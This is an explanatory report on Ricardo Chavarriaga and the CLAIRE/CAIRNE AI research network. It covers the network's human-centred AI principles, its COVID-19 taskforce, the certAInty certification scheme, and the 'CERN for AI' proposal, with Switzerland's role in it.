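# Ricardo Chavarriaga, CLAIRE and the European vision for human-centred AI research

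## Who is Ricardo Chavarriaga, and what is CLAIRE?

CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, is an association of several hundred research groups. It campaigns for public investment in AI research and for "human-centred" AI, which roughly means AI that supports people instead of replacing them. It launched in 2018 and changed its acronym to CAIRNE in October 2024. Ricardo Chavarriaga, a researcher at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW), heads its Swiss office.

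Three academics other than Chavarriaga founded the network. According to DFKI's *CAIRNE*, Holger Hoos was professor of machine learning at Leiden University in the Netherlands, Morten Irgens was vice rector of Oslo Metropolitan University, and Philipp Slusallek was a scientific director at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. European governments had just started to take an interest in AI. On 10 April 2018, 25 European countries signed a letter of intent to do more on AI research, and on 25 April the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a communication with a preliminary AI strategy. CLAIRE credited both steps with prompting the initiative.

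The founders responded with a vision document, which they released with a list of signatures on 18 June 2018. Slusallek and his co-authors opened it with an argument about competition. AI would transform industries and societies everywhere, they wrote, and in the United States private investors were already spending heavily on it and the government had had a plan since 2016. The signatories asked European and national leaders for a steep increase in research support, and they wanted AI that complements human intelligence. Sources differ on how many people signed. DFKI's *600 Experts in Artificial Intelligence Sign a Letter Calling for European Action* gives 600, CLAIRE's *Press Releases* gives 660 in the title for the same day, and other accounts give "over 550". The list stayed open online afterwards, so late signatures may explain some of the difference.

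Companies already do AI research, but CLAIRE argues that taxpayers should fund it too because it is too important to leave to industry. CLAIRE's *FAQ* compares AI with the sequencing of the human genome, which CLAIRE regards in the same way. CLAIRE also worried about researchers leaving Europe, and about Europeans coming to depend on systems that others had built around different values. To address these problems, it proposed a network of centres of excellence across the continent with a central research facility as its hub.

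### From petition to association

The campaign incorporated in Belgium on 31 January 2020 as an AISBL, the Belgian legal form for international non-profit associations. CAIRNE represents its members and sells no AI products or services. It promotes European AI in the media and at events, helps laboratories in different countries work together, and joins bids for funding from Horizon, the EU's research programme. Nine European governments, the European Space Agency and the main European and American associations of AI researchers have sent letters supporting its vision, though these letters do not commit anyone to paying for anything.

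CLAIRE's headquarters are in The Hague. It had early offices in Saarbrücken, Prague and Rome, and in May and June 2021 it held launch events for four more in Zurich, Oslo, Paris and Brussels. CLAIRE gave each new office a speciality: European AI policy in Brussels, startups in Oslo, public-private partnerships in Paris, and "AI for Good" and work with NGOs committed to it in Zurich (CLAIRE, 2021).

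Membership grew quickly at first. ZHAW's *Online Datalab Seminar* (2020) put it at more than 300 research groups in April 2020. By May 2021 CLAIRE counted over 390 groups and institutions in 36 countries, with more than 22,000 employees, and when the network turned five in 2023 ZHAW reported more than 470 laboratories. The total has barely changed since then. In December 2025 Elettra Sincrotrone Trieste (2025), an Italian research centre whose IT group had just joined, reported over 500 groups in 39 countries. CAIRNE's *Research Network* gives a more exact count of 492 laboratories and institutions in 41 countries. Elettra probably took its figure from CAIRNE's general description of itself, which also uses the round number 500, so 492 looks safer.

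CAIRNE says these groups have over 27,000 staff and together form the largest AI research network in the world. That figure includes everyone who works for a member group, most of whom may never have done anything for CAIRNE. The separate count of more than 4,000 individual supporters is not a very good measure of expertise either. CAIRNE says most of them are scientists and technologists, but CLAIRE also invited non-experts to sign.

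After using "CLAIRE" for five years without trouble, the association learned that somebody held a trademark on it. It changed the acronym on its lawyers' advice, not for policy reasons. L3S, a German research centre and member of the association, dates the switch to 1 October 2024. The association's full name and legal body did not change.

### All of AI, all of Europe

CLAIRE's motto commits it to excellence in "all of AI" and "all of Europe", with a human-centred focus. "All of AI" is easiest to understand by comparing CLAIRE with the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network of the same age. An open letter calling for ELLIS came out before CLAIRE's vision document, and CLAIRE has always acknowledged it as an inspiration. ELLIS focuses on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve by finding patterns in data. ELLIS Unit Graz's *About ELLIS*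 calls machine learning the driving force of modern AI.

CLAIRE's founders thought that was too narrow a base for a European programme. In its FAQ, CLAIRE answered "Absolutely not" to the question of whether AI nowadays is just machine learning. Its main counterexample was automated reasoning, in which a program derives conclusions by logical rules. Engineers use it to check that complicated software and chips, including the chips that run machine learning, are free of bugs. CLAIRE expected the next leap forward to come from combining automated reasoning with machine learning, and pointed out that Europe was strong in both.

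Machine learning has driven most of the visible progress since, so ELLIS seems to have better predicted where results would come from. But CLAIRE also wanted breadth because reasoning methods help make a system reliable and safe. That reason holds whichever technique performs best on benchmarks, and it ties "all of AI" to the human-centred part of the motto.

The two networks also differ in how they work. ELLIS operates through local units at selected institutions and runs its own research programmes and a pan-European scheme for doctoral students and postdocs. Kitson (2026), in *Ireland joins European network of AI research labs*, reported 49 units at the end of October 2026, after new ones joined from Ireland, Norway, France, Germany and Austria. Comparing that number with CAIRNE's 492 members would be misleading, because the Irish unit alone belongs to a national centre with more than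 288 principal investigators from 15 research organisations, whereas a single university group can count as one CAIRNE member.

CLAIRE and ELLIS have been on friendly terms, at least in public. In June 2018 CLAIRE welcomed the ELLIS proposal and said it was already working with some of its supporters. It also put ELLIS supporters on its advisory group for machine learning, and the two groups tried to coordinate what they said to the Commission.

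### Chavarriaga's route to the network

Chavarriaga came to AI policy late, from electronics and neuroscience. He finished a degree in electronics engineering at the Pontificia Universidad Javeriana in Cali, Colombia, in 1998, according to ZHAW's *Dr. Ricardo Chavarriaga*. In 2000 he moved to EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, where he took a doctorate in computational neuroscience, the study of the brain using mathematical models and simulation. After three years at the Idiap Research Institute, also in Switzerland, he returned to EPFL in 2009 and stayed for more than a decade as a research scientist and lecturer.

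His subject was brain-machine interfaces, which measure activity in the nervous system, infer what the person intends to do, and turn that into a command for a machine such as a prosthetic limb. Much of his work uses EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. He has repeatedly studied the error-related potential, a signal that appears when a person notices that something has gone wrong. A machine that can detect this signal gets feedback without anyone pressing a button. In 2021, Chavarriaga and his co-authors published a way of using the signal to adapt the skills of an assistive robot arm to its user.

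Some of his papers are about how these systems fail. In 2020 he and other researchers showed that tiny, deliberate disturbances to the signal can cause errors in spelling devices that people control by brain activity alone. In a 2023 paper, he and his colleagues found that EEG-based interfaces are vulnerable to backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a hidden trigger in the system. Most of his work since 2020 has dealt in some way with the related question of how anyone can trust a machine that learns.

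He explained the move to Zurich in ZHAW's *The brain as a code machine* (2021). Towards the end of his time at EPFL he had become interested in how inventions leave the laboratory, and he wanted an institution that did applied research and knew how to work with companies. In 2019 ZHAW had taken the lead in setting up a Swiss office for CLAIRE, and he started at both the university and the office in January 2020. He has kept doing research alongside the networking because he thinks it helps him understand the difficulties of building a technology and people's fears about it.

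He now leads the Responsible AI Innovation group at ZHAW. ZHAW's *Responsible AI Innovation* describes work on the technical, ethical and governance sides of AI, mainly where a system strongly affects people, as in healthcare. One current project puts sensors in children's ankle braces so that software can tailor the brace to the pressure they record. Another, AI4REALNET, continues until March 2027 and develops AI to assist the people who run electricity grids, railways and air traffic. The group has also worked on certifying AI systems, and CAIRNE is one of its partners.

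Since 2017, Chavarriaga has also chaired a group on neurotechnologies for brain-machine interfaces at the standards body of the IEEE, the international engineers' association. He has roles in two other groups there, one on the responsible design of neurotechnology and one on how organisations should govern AI. From April 2019 to April 2023, he was a fellow of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation that trains diplomats and officials.

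### The Swiss office

The office connects Swiss laboratories, companies, public bodies and international organisations with one another and with partners elsewhere in Europe. ZHAW's *CLAIRE* also describes public events where people can learn what AI can do and discuss its effects. CLAIRE gave the office the theme "AI for Good", while ZHAW's *AI made in Europe* describes the office's main job as building up the network's ties to industry. At the launch, Chavarriaga argued that AI will benefit society only if research, industry and national and international organisations have strong links.

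Switzerland is outside the EU, so its government has no vote on EU decisions about AI research and regulation. An office in a European network gives Swiss researchers another way to be heard. For CLAIRE, the Zurich and Oslo offices were a sign that "all of Europe" includes countries outside the EU.

During its first months, in 2020, the office gathered endorsements for CLAIRE from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), which advises the federal government on new technology, and from groups at EPFL, ETH Zurich and the University of Basel. CLAIRE began mapping AI activities in Switzerland with SATW and SGAICO, the Swiss association of AI researchers. It also set up a COVID-19 taskforce that spring.

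By 2023 CLAIRE listed 19 Swiss members in its research network. They included two laboratories at EPFL, two at ETH Zurich, groups at the universities of Basel, Bern, Fribourg and Zurich, and two research institutes, Idiap in Martigny and IDSIA in Lugano. Six of the advisory board's seven members came from laboratories on the list. The office reached the French-, German- and Italian-speaking parts of the country, but its host, ZHAW, had the largest share of the network, with six of the 19 members.

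The office held its public launch online on 26 May 2021, more than a year after it had started work. Speakers came from CERN (the particle physics laboratory near Geneva), Microsoft, UNESCO, the World Intellectual Property Organization, EPFL and the Swiss government's secretariat for research. For the rest of that year, CLAIRE lists an event on AI in agriculture that the office co-organised, a panel on principles for trustworthy AI at a conference of the chip maker NVIDIA, a panel on neurotechnology and social justice, and a meetup with a Swiss group for women in data science. From 2022 the network offered training courses with NVIDIA, in which participants practised remotely on the company's processors and could earn a certificate.

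There is little record of the office's work after that. The last event on its page is a meetup on AI in computer games, on 13 June 2023. This was well before the acronym changed, so a move to a new website does not explain the gap. However, an office like this can do useful work by introducing people to each other without announcing it.

Chavarriaga still heads the Zurich office. ZHAW lists him in that role in a profile that includes his papers from 2026, and on his own website he puts the office "first and foremost" among his efforts to promote responsible innovation. But the 13 talks and events he listed for 2025 suggest that he spends his time on other work. None of the entries mentions CAIRNE. They include a UNESCO meeting in Paris on the ethics of neurotechnology and a seminar at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences in the Vatican, and several were ZHAW events that he helped to organise.

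The newer Swiss Centre for Responsible AI (SCRAI) may have taken over part of the office's work. It is a "think-and-do tank" that helps organisations use AI legally and in line with society's expectations. Chavarriaga has led ZHAW's project for SCRAI since April 2025, and the project runs until the end of 2029. SATW, the academy that endorsed CLAIRE in 2020, introduced him as an expert from ZHAW and SCRAI when its *Responsible AI* presented his advice to small Swiss firms.

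## What do CLAIRE and Chavarriaga mean by human-centred AI, and how have they practised it?

CLAIRE's FAQ gives a full definition of human-centred AI that covers much more than supporting people instead of replacing them. Some parts of the definition would constrain a developer much more than others.

Human-centred AI begins with human values, human judgement and fundamental rights. The rights are the firmest part because courts already enforce many of them, whereas Europeans disagree about values. AI should also complement human intelligence, not replace it. This is hard to apply because one program can do both. The same X-ray software might help a radiologist catch more tumours or let the hospital employ fewer radiologists.

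CLAIRE also wants developers to look at AI from societal, psychological, economic, technological and ethical perspectives. AI systems should be transparent, explainable, fair and "socially compatible". CLAIRE explains fairness as avoiding hidden bias or discrimination but doesn't define the other three terms. Finally, the people who develop and deploy AI should consider carefully what disruption it can cause, though a company could do this and still go ahead.

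The EU has a similar list. In April 2019 its High-Level Expert Group on AI presented the guidelines that the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises, after more than 500 comments on a first draft. They set seven requirements for trustworthy AI:

| EU requirement | What it asks for | Nearest part of CLAIRE's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions and oversee the system | Human judgement, fundamental rights |
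| Technical robustness and safety | Security, accuracy, reproducible results and a fallback plan | None |
| Privacy and data governance | Data protection, good data and controlled access to it | Fundamental rights, which include privacy |
| Transparency | Traceable systems, explained decisions, and people who know they are dealing with AI | Transparent, explainable |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No unfair bias, and access for everyone regardless of disability | Fair |
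| Societal and environmental well-being | Benefits for all, including future generations, and sustainability | Socially compatible, attention to disruption |
| Accountability | Clear responsibility, audits and redress | None |

The EU's list is more practical, especially on safety and accountability. CLAIRE really adds only one idea, that AI should complement people. The EU requires human oversight, but a company could claim to meet that requirement after replacing fifty employees with a system and keeping one to supervise it.

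### Learning and reasoning

CLAIRE looks to combining machine learning with automated reasoning to make AI reliable, though its definition of human-centred AI does not include reliability. Engineers can prove some properties of a system that follows explicit rules, but it is hard to be sure how a learned system will behave in unfamiliar situations. One way to combine the two is to have the learned part propose an answer and the reasoning part check it.

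The results of 2025 and 2026 support this best in mathematics and software, where a learned model can write a proof and a separate program can check every step, so a mistake gets caught however convincing the proof looks. Engineers can also reason about the learned model itself. Denzel, Brunner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, recommend abstract interpretation, which works out what a neural network could do across a range of inputs at once. It needs much less computing time than running thousands of simulated tests.

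Most uses of AI have no such checker, because nobody can write a formal rule for a good summary or good advice to a patient. In KMU-Magazin (2026), a Swiss magazine for small and medium-sized firms, Chavarriaga still listed hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), poor transparency and unpredictable behaviour among the problems of current models. CLAIRE was probably right that reasoning can make some systems more reliable, but these are mainly systems whose answers a program can check.

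### Chavarriaga's version

Chavarriaga's own framework is responsible research and innovation, a general approach to new technology. He contributed to a 2019 OECD paper on what it means for neurotechnology companies. CLAIRE's definition mostly describes what a finished system should be like, while his principles are about what people should do before and after they build it.

On his website, Chavarriaga first asks whether building a system is morally justified and whether the solution is in proportion to the problem. Developers should then weigh the known risks and benefits, and deal with the ethical, legal and social consequences early. Because some risks only show up once customers are using a product, developers also have to keep monitoring it after release and reduce any harm they find. The law should protect users and make clear who is liable when a previously unknown risk causes harm.

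Starting with justification matters because it leaves open the option of not building the system. A transparent, unbiased system with a pointless or degrading purpose could meet much of CLAIRE's definition and still fail this test. The principles are weaker on liability, since Chavarriaga asks for clear rules without saying who should pay. He also wants consumers to think of these products as unfinished, with known and unknown risks. This advice is honest, but a company could use it to argue that its customers had accepted those risks.

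His article in KMU-Magazin makes a commercial case for similar ideas. Small and medium-sized firms make up over 99% of Swiss companies and provide two thirds of the country's jobs, but he thinks they use AI too little. Many cannot judge what a system will do in practice. Some overestimate their own abilities and pay for pilot projects that never grow, while others miss good opportunities. A custom system can be expensive, and firms that buy from a supplier can lose control over data protection, security and long-term costs. Many are also waiting for clearer law. The Swiss government announced its approach to AI regulation in early 2025 and planned a draft bill for the end of 2026. Chavarriaga warns that firms that wait may pay more to comply later.

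His remedy is "responsible AI", by which he means practices for keeping a system trustworthy while a firm develops, introduces and runs it. These include managing risks, defining numerical measures of trustworthiness, and tracking them alongside ordinary performance. He argues that this can make assessment cheaper, win customers' trust and get products to market sooner. A small firm can start with four questions: what problem should the AI solve, what data will it use, who is responsible, and how will the firm check quality, safety and benefit?

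The questions are sensible, and the first resembles his principle of justification. But he gives no figures for the savings. He says only that responsible AI "can" bring these advantages, while SATW calls the payoff "real" in its English summary of the article. He also has an interest in the answer, because he recommends SCRAI, the Swiss centre for responsible AI that he co-founded, as one place to get help.

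According to ZHAW's *Shaping AI responsibly*, SCRAI started with money from DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities, and has recently become an independent association. ZHAW provides the technical expertise and the University of Zurich the legal expertise. Zurich's university of teacher education studies how employees and teams respond to AI, and Zurich's university of the arts works on design and the user's point of view. Combining these fields is close to what CLAIRE means by taking several perspectives into account.

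### The COVID-19 taskforce

CLAIRE's main attempt to put its ideas into practice was a volunteer taskforce it launched on 20 March 2020, early in the pandemic. About 150 AI researchers had joined by the end of the month. Gianluca Bontempi, a computer scientist in Brussels, and Emanuela Girardi, of the Italian organisation Pop AI, led the taskforce together, and Chavarriaga was one of six coordinators.

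*The CLAIRE COVID-19 initiative* (Bontempi, Chavarriaga and colleagues, 2021) reports that CLAIRE offered 11 research topics, seven of which attracted a leader and enough volunteers. The largest group, with 47 people, worked on CT scans and X-rays. Another 36 studied people's movements and the symptoms they reported, and 30 worked on scheduling scarce staff and equipment. Smaller groups worked on bioinformatics, epidemiology, social media and robotics. The group sizes add up to more than 150, presumably because volunteers could choose more than one topic.

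Within two months, the bioinformatics group had released a collection of datasets for drug repurposing, the search for existing drugs that might work against a new disease. It joined data on proteins, genes, drugs and the virus's interactions with its human host into one network. Bontempi and colleagues call it the world's first comprehensive collection of its kind. Other volunteers drafted review papers on medical scans and robotics, and the taskforce compiled a catalogue of 129 resources, including 30 datasets and 21 open funding calls. This work was mainly useful to other researchers.

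*The CLAIRE COVID-19 Initiative*, a later article by Bontempi, Chavarriaga and colleagues for the website AIhub, also credits the initiative with tools for diagnosis from CT scans and an "Infodemic Observatory" that tracked misinformation on social media. The scan work led to a partnership with two Italian organisations to give CLAIRE's members AI tools that run on powerful computers. The credit for the Observatory is more doubtful, because in the 2021 paper the coordinators had attributed it to Manlio De Domenico, who led the social media group, and his own laboratory in Italy.

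Getting data was the biggest obstacle. In a case study for the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations discussion forum, CLAIRE reported that almost every group had trouble with it. The causes included privacy rules, a lack of policies on data collection, and hospitals and governments without joined-up systems for gathering and storing data. Medical experts and officials were also too busy with the pandemic to help much, so the volunteers had to work out for themselves which problems to tackle. The groups that produced results fastest had picked topics close to what they already knew. Coordinating up to 47 people remotely took a lot of effort, and the coordinators admitted that unpaid work like this might be hard to sustain.

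The trouble with data also strained CLAIRE's principles somewhat. Bontempi and colleagues warned that governments can easily introduce AI systems in an emergency but then struggle to withdraw them, harming privacy and other rights. Yet in its case study CLAIRE suggested clear, fast ways to grant exceptions so that researchers could reuse existing data in an emergency. It wanted oversight of those exceptions, a reasonable compromise, but did not say who would provide it or when the exceptions would end.

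The paper ends with seven recommendations:

1. Qualified volunteers should not let the difficulty of working with experts and authorities in a crisis put them off.
2. Governments and others who plan for crises should take account of what volunteer experts can contribute.
3. Research teams should deal with ethics, data standards and data management at the start, and consider open licences.
4. Europe should develop a shared data space and open up medical data for science while protecting people's anonymity, dignity and rights.
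5. Europe should establish a very large AI hub, or "lighthouse centre".
6. Hospitals and AI researchers should set up stable collaborations before the next crisis.
7. Scientists should learn the collaboration tools that software companies use.

The recommendations on data and hospitals follow most directly from what went wrong. The case for a hub is weaker, and CLAIRE had been asking for one since 2018. Bontempi and colleagues point out that large institutes, such as Germany's Robert Koch Institute, could redirect staff quickly and give governments a single point of contact. A hub might have done the same for AI, but it would not by itself have made hospital data easier to get.

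There is little evidence that hospitals or governments used the results. The paper names one hospital, Galliera in Genoa, where a collaboration on scheduling staff and operating rooms was "underway", but reports no outcome. The scheduling group's leader had already published on both problems before the pandemic. The coordinators name no government that changed a decision because of the taskforce's work. The released datasets may have helped researchers elsewhere, but there is better evidence that CLAIRE could mobilise people quickly than that its taskforce helped patients.

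### From principle to test

The taskforce had little time to work out what "human-centred" should mean for a particular system. Chavarriaga's certAInty project addressed part of that problem. He led it with his ZHAW colleague Joanna Weng from November 2022 to December 2024, in partnership with CertX, a certification company in Fribourg, and with funding from the Swiss innovation agency Innosuisse. In 2020 the EU's expert group had turned its seven requirements into a checklist that developers fill in themselves. certAInty was meant to give an outside certifier something to test.

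The team analysed 38 documents on regulation and standards. From these it drew up objectives for developers to achieve and "means of compliance" for demonstrating that they have achieved them. It then looked for technical methods of measurement. *AI Assessment in Practice* (Frischknecht-Gruber, Denzel and colleagues, 2024) lists 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance. Human oversight accounts for 62 of the objectives and safety for only two.

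Denzel and colleagues show how this works with a program that classifies images of skin lesions, some of them cancerous. They used a public collection of 25,331 images in nine diagnostic categories. In certAInty, the EU's requirement of robustness becomes the objective of verifying that the trained model works under the conditions in which people will use it. For a skin camera, those conditions include electronic noise and changes in lighting. The means of compliance is to test the model on clean images, then with each disturbance separately, and then with both together.

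The researchers added artificial noise to the test images and changed their brightness in steps. They ran 1,000 simulations per image at each level, then calculated the average accuracy and a 95% confidence interval, which shows how uncertain the average is. With a small change in brightness, the program was right 72.6% of the time, plus or minus 7 percentage points. With stronger noise and brightness changes together, accuracy fell to 67.5%, plus or minus 35 points. The upper end of that range is above 100%, so the exact interval is hard to take literally, but the program clearly became less dependable.

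Another objective covers how far a doctor can rely on the probabilities that the program attaches to its answers. If the program gives each diagnosis in a set a 90% probability, about 90% of them should be right. To check this, the researchers sorted the predictions into bands by probability, measured the gap between probability and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, so a perfect score is zero. The average gap was 0.09 with the small brightness change and 0.21 with the strongest combined disturbance, so the probabilities became less reliable as the images got worse.

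But it is impossible to say whether the program passed, because Denzel and colleagues set no target for their example. Under certAInty, the applicant chooses the measures, sets the expected performance and justifies the choice. A single pass mark for all AI would make little sense, since different uses need different targets. Still, a lot depends on whether the certifier is willing to reject a target that is too low.

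In 2024 the scheme did not yet cover fairness, data privacy or data governance. Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues noted that there are no universally accepted measures of fairness. They also found large language models hard to assess, because the models' behaviour depends on context and is sometimes unpredictable. *certAInty* (Denzel, Forster and colleagues, 2025) includes fairness and data governance in the scheme's scope, but ZHAW's account of the finished framework names only reliability, transparency, human control and safety as core dimensions. In *Developing a framework for certifying AI systems*, ZHAW reports that CertX already uses the framework to assess AI systems, but does not say how many have passed or failed.

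### Is "human-centred" too broad?

Critics think the term is so vague that it rules nothing out. For example, *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?* (2025) lists attributes including human values, empathy, trust, decision-making and attention to human limitations, and almost any company could claim a few of those. *Making sense of the human in human-centered AI* adds that people who use the phrase rarely examine what they mean by "human".

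In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2025) argues that all AI is human-centred, whether its designers intend it or not. Guest defines AI as any relationship in which a device appears to take over some human mental work, which covers everything from an abacus to a chatbot. The useful question is then what the device does to people. It can enhance their abilities, as an abacus does. It can also replace human work harmlessly, or displace it so that people lose skills and the labour behind the machine is hidden.

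This exposes a problem with CLAIRE's phrase "complement rather than replace", which seems to count against the alarm clock. Alarm clocks replaced the "knocker-uppers" who were paid to wake British workers. Guest considers that replacement neutral, and few people would want the old job back. The phrase also does little to distinguish a European vision from that of a large American company, since IBM researchers whom Guest quotes likewise define human-centred AI as augmenting human abilities rather than displacing them.

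Guest's own categories can be too sweeping, though. Guest classes essay-writing language models, image generators and companion chatbots all as harmful displacement, but also says that a calculator can harm a child who has not yet learned to add while leaving an adult's skills intact. By the same reasoning, a language model might harm a student who is learning to write but do little harm to an experienced writer.

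certAInty answers the critics on reliability and, to some extent, transparency. A developer who has to measure accuracy on noisy images can get a bad result, which is more than CLAIRE's definition alone can produce. It does much less for the idea that AI should complement people. The scheme sorts systems into four levels of human involvement, from tools that only assist to systems that act alone. Some objectives protect people's ability to make decisions, but because acting alone is one of the levels, replacing a person does not seem to disqualify a system. The AI4REALNET project at ZHAW takes the idea more directly as a design goal, since its AI is meant to complement human operators.

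Chavarriaga demands that developers justify a product before they build it. This requirement would rule out more products than any of these tests would. It is also the hardest to certify, because an accuracy score cannot show whether a product should exist.

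## What is the "CERN for AI" proposal, and where would Switzerland fit?

A "CERN for AI" would be a large public research centre with the kind of computing power that otherwise only big companies have. It is named after CERN, where countries share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone. CLAIRE made the idea one of its main demands in 2018, but the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) credits it to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who proposed it at the AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2017. CLAIRE's reading list on the subject, *CERN for AI*, includes his New York Times article from July 2017.

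### A hub that borrows its scientists

Under CLAIRE's plan, any suitable laboratory could join the network, and selected ones would become regional centres of excellence. The hub would have a "Google-scale" computing centre, robotics laboratories, and test facilities for uses such as self-driving vehicles and farming. Programmers and hardware experts would support the researchers, who could also use shared datasets.

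No scientist would have a permanent job at the hub. Researchers would come temporarily from their own laboratories, work on large joint projects, and take what they had learned home. CLAIRE chose this arrangement so that the hub would not drain talent from everywhere else. CLAIRE's *Memo on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Europe* explains that universities need these people to train the next generation, and local companies need them as partners.

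CLAIRE wrote the memo in response to two articles that The Economist published on 20 September 2018. The magazine expected the Commission to announce a loose research network with no central hub, and doubted that this would work. CLAIRE agreed, because it wanted a place to scale up promising methods until they could compete with the best in the world. The argument for a hub has held up well for computing, since a hundred laboratories with a few processors each cannot train a model that needs thousands of processors working together.

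The staffing rule fits that goal less well, because training a large model takes an experienced team many months, and under CLAIRE's plan the scientists would keep leaving just as they became good at it.

CLAIRE expected the whole programme to last at least ten years and cost about ten times as much as a FET Flagship, then the EU's largest type of research project. Flagships had budgets of about €1 billion over a decade, so CLAIRE was asking for roughly €10 billion, or €1 billion a year. It said this was in the same range as CERN's budget and wanted the EU, national governments and industry to share the cost.

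### From €10 billion to €100 billion

CLAIRE made its case more urgently after ChatGPT appeared. Hoos and Irgens prepared its statement of 26 June 2023 with contributions from five other people, not including Chavarriaga. Hoos and Irgens wrote that EU investment in AI had "mostly failed" because the EU had spread its money over many modest projects and hoped that coordination would turn them into something big. Meanwhile, a few companies outside Europe had built the large generative models, and European firms and public services were coming to depend on them. Hoos and Irgens expected economic and political dependence to follow.

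They were right that Europe depends on American AI. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) quotes a June 2026 report in which the Commission expected European businesses and public authorities to keep relying on American providers. The five largest cloud companies in the EU were all American. It is harder to show that scattered funding caused this dependence. One big research centre would not have changed electricity prices, which can be two or three times as high in the EU as in the United States or China, or the fact that most private AI investment goes to American companies.

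The 2023 statement also used CLAIRE's comparison with the human genome as a precedent. According to the statement, the company Celera Genomics set out to sequence the genome for profit in the 1990s, and a massive public effort followed. But the public Human Genome Project started in 1990, eight years before Celera existed. It already had laboratories, staff and data when Celera was founded, whereas a CERN for AI would start years behind the companies. Sequencing the genome was also a finite task, and the published sequence stayed useful. A language model can be out of date within months, so a public AI centre would have to keep spending. The precedent better supports the case for openness, since anyone could use the public sequence without paying Celera.

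In November 2023 CLAIRE and euRobotics, a European robotics association, proposed a "moonshot" built around a CERN for AI. They wanted Europeans to have, by 2030, alternatives to foreign generative AI that meet all seven of the EU's requirements for trustworthy AI. According to AIhub's *CLAIRE and euRobotics join forces on European AI “moonshot” proposal* (2023), the plan called for €100 billion over six years from EU members and associated countries, which are non-EU countries that pay to join the EU's research programmes.

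That is about €17 billion a year, or 17 times the 2018 figure. It is also more than the average annual budget of Horizon Europe. *Horizon package 2021–2027*, from the Swiss government's research secretariat (SERI), puts that programme's budget at €95.5 billion over seven years. But €17 billion a year is not much by the industry's standards. In January 2025 Microsoft's chief executive said his company alone would spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year.

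### What the EU is building

In February 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised to "replicate the success story" of CERN for AI (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). She meant AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for training the most advanced models.

Some press reports gave the gigafactories' cost as €200 billion, which is ten times too high. In *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the European Commission set aside €20 billion for the four gigafactories it then planned. The €200 billion was the total AI investment the Commission hoped to bring about, and most of it was not public money. Protothema's *European Commission* (2025) attributes €150 billion to pledges from the AI Champions industry initiative and the other €50 billion to InvestAI.

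The plan has grown since then. On 30 July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven gigafactories at a total cost of about €30 billion. Each would have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips, and together they would more than double the EU's AI computing power. The EU and its members would contribute about €10 billion and private investors €20 billion. But *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reported that only about €1 billion was committed. Most of the public money has to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

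Companies will lead the groups that build and run the sites. EuroHPC, the joint body through which the EU and other countries buy supercomputers, will pay for a share of the computing time together with the governments involved. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes the public money as an "anchor customer" that makes the investment less risky for everyone else. In 2023, CLAIRE asked for infrastructure that the public would own and operate. Buying computing time may be a sensible way to get computers built, but it gives the public much less say than owning them would.

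The research side is much smaller. In 2025 the Commission also promised a European AI Research Council to pool resources. The closest thing to it so far is RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), a pilot that began in November 2025. It brings together computing, data and expertise for scientists but has no central laboratory.

| Part of CLAIRE's plan | What the EU had or planned by December 2026 |
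|---|---|
| Very large computing centre | Up to seven gigafactories, with bidding still open for some of them |
| Public ownership and operation | Industry leads; the public sector buys computing time |
| One place where visiting scientists work together | No equivalent; RAISE connects researchers at their own institutions |
| Large research missions that the hub coordinates | None in the gigafactory plan; users choose their own projects |
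| Regional centres of excellence | EU-funded research networks, without a hub |

The gigafactories will not end Europe's dependence on foreign technology either, because the chips will be American. According to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the builders. A European company could train its own model on these machines instead of renting an American one, but it would still need American suppliers to expand them.

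### Where Switzerland fits

CERN is based in Switzerland, partly because its founders wanted a neutral host, and it is older than the EU, so von der Leyen's comparison raised the question of whether the Swiss could take part. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*, a Commission spokeswoman replied that the initiative was normally for EU countries and that the mention of CERN was symbolic. The early 2025 article wrongly assigns all €200 billion to gigafactories, but it gives the clearest account of Chavarriaga's view of the proposal.

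Chavarriaga wanted Switzerland to claim an important role in AI more actively. He argued that it had a lot to gain from exchanging talent, capital and innovation with the EU, and from access to a larger market, semiconductors and European computing centres. In return, it could offer strong research, good technological infrastructure and its many small and medium-sized firms. He thought a partnership between the public sector and smaller companies would set Europe apart from the United States, where a few very large companies dominate.

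He argued that a deal would benefit both sides, but governments often pass up such deals. Andrea Rizzoli, who directs the Dalle Molle Institute, a Swiss AI laboratory in Lugano, told Swissinfo that access would depend "solely on political choices". In his worst case, the EU would treat AI as a strategic field and exclude non-members, as it had in cybersecurity. The Swiss government was not pushing hard at the time. Its communications ministry said there were no concrete discussions about joining or hosting a CERN for AI.

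Switzerland's access to EU programmes has improved since then. On 10 November 2025 it signed an agreement associating it with Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe Programme, backdated to the start of that year. Swiss researchers can again lead projects and receive EU money for them. According to SERI's *Status update* (2025), they also gained full access to Horizon Europe's strategic calls for 2026 and 2027, including those on AI, so Rizzoli's worst case has not happened there. It did happen in part of Digital Europe, which remains closed to the Swiss in cybersecurity and in semiconductors, one of the gains on Chavarriaga's list.

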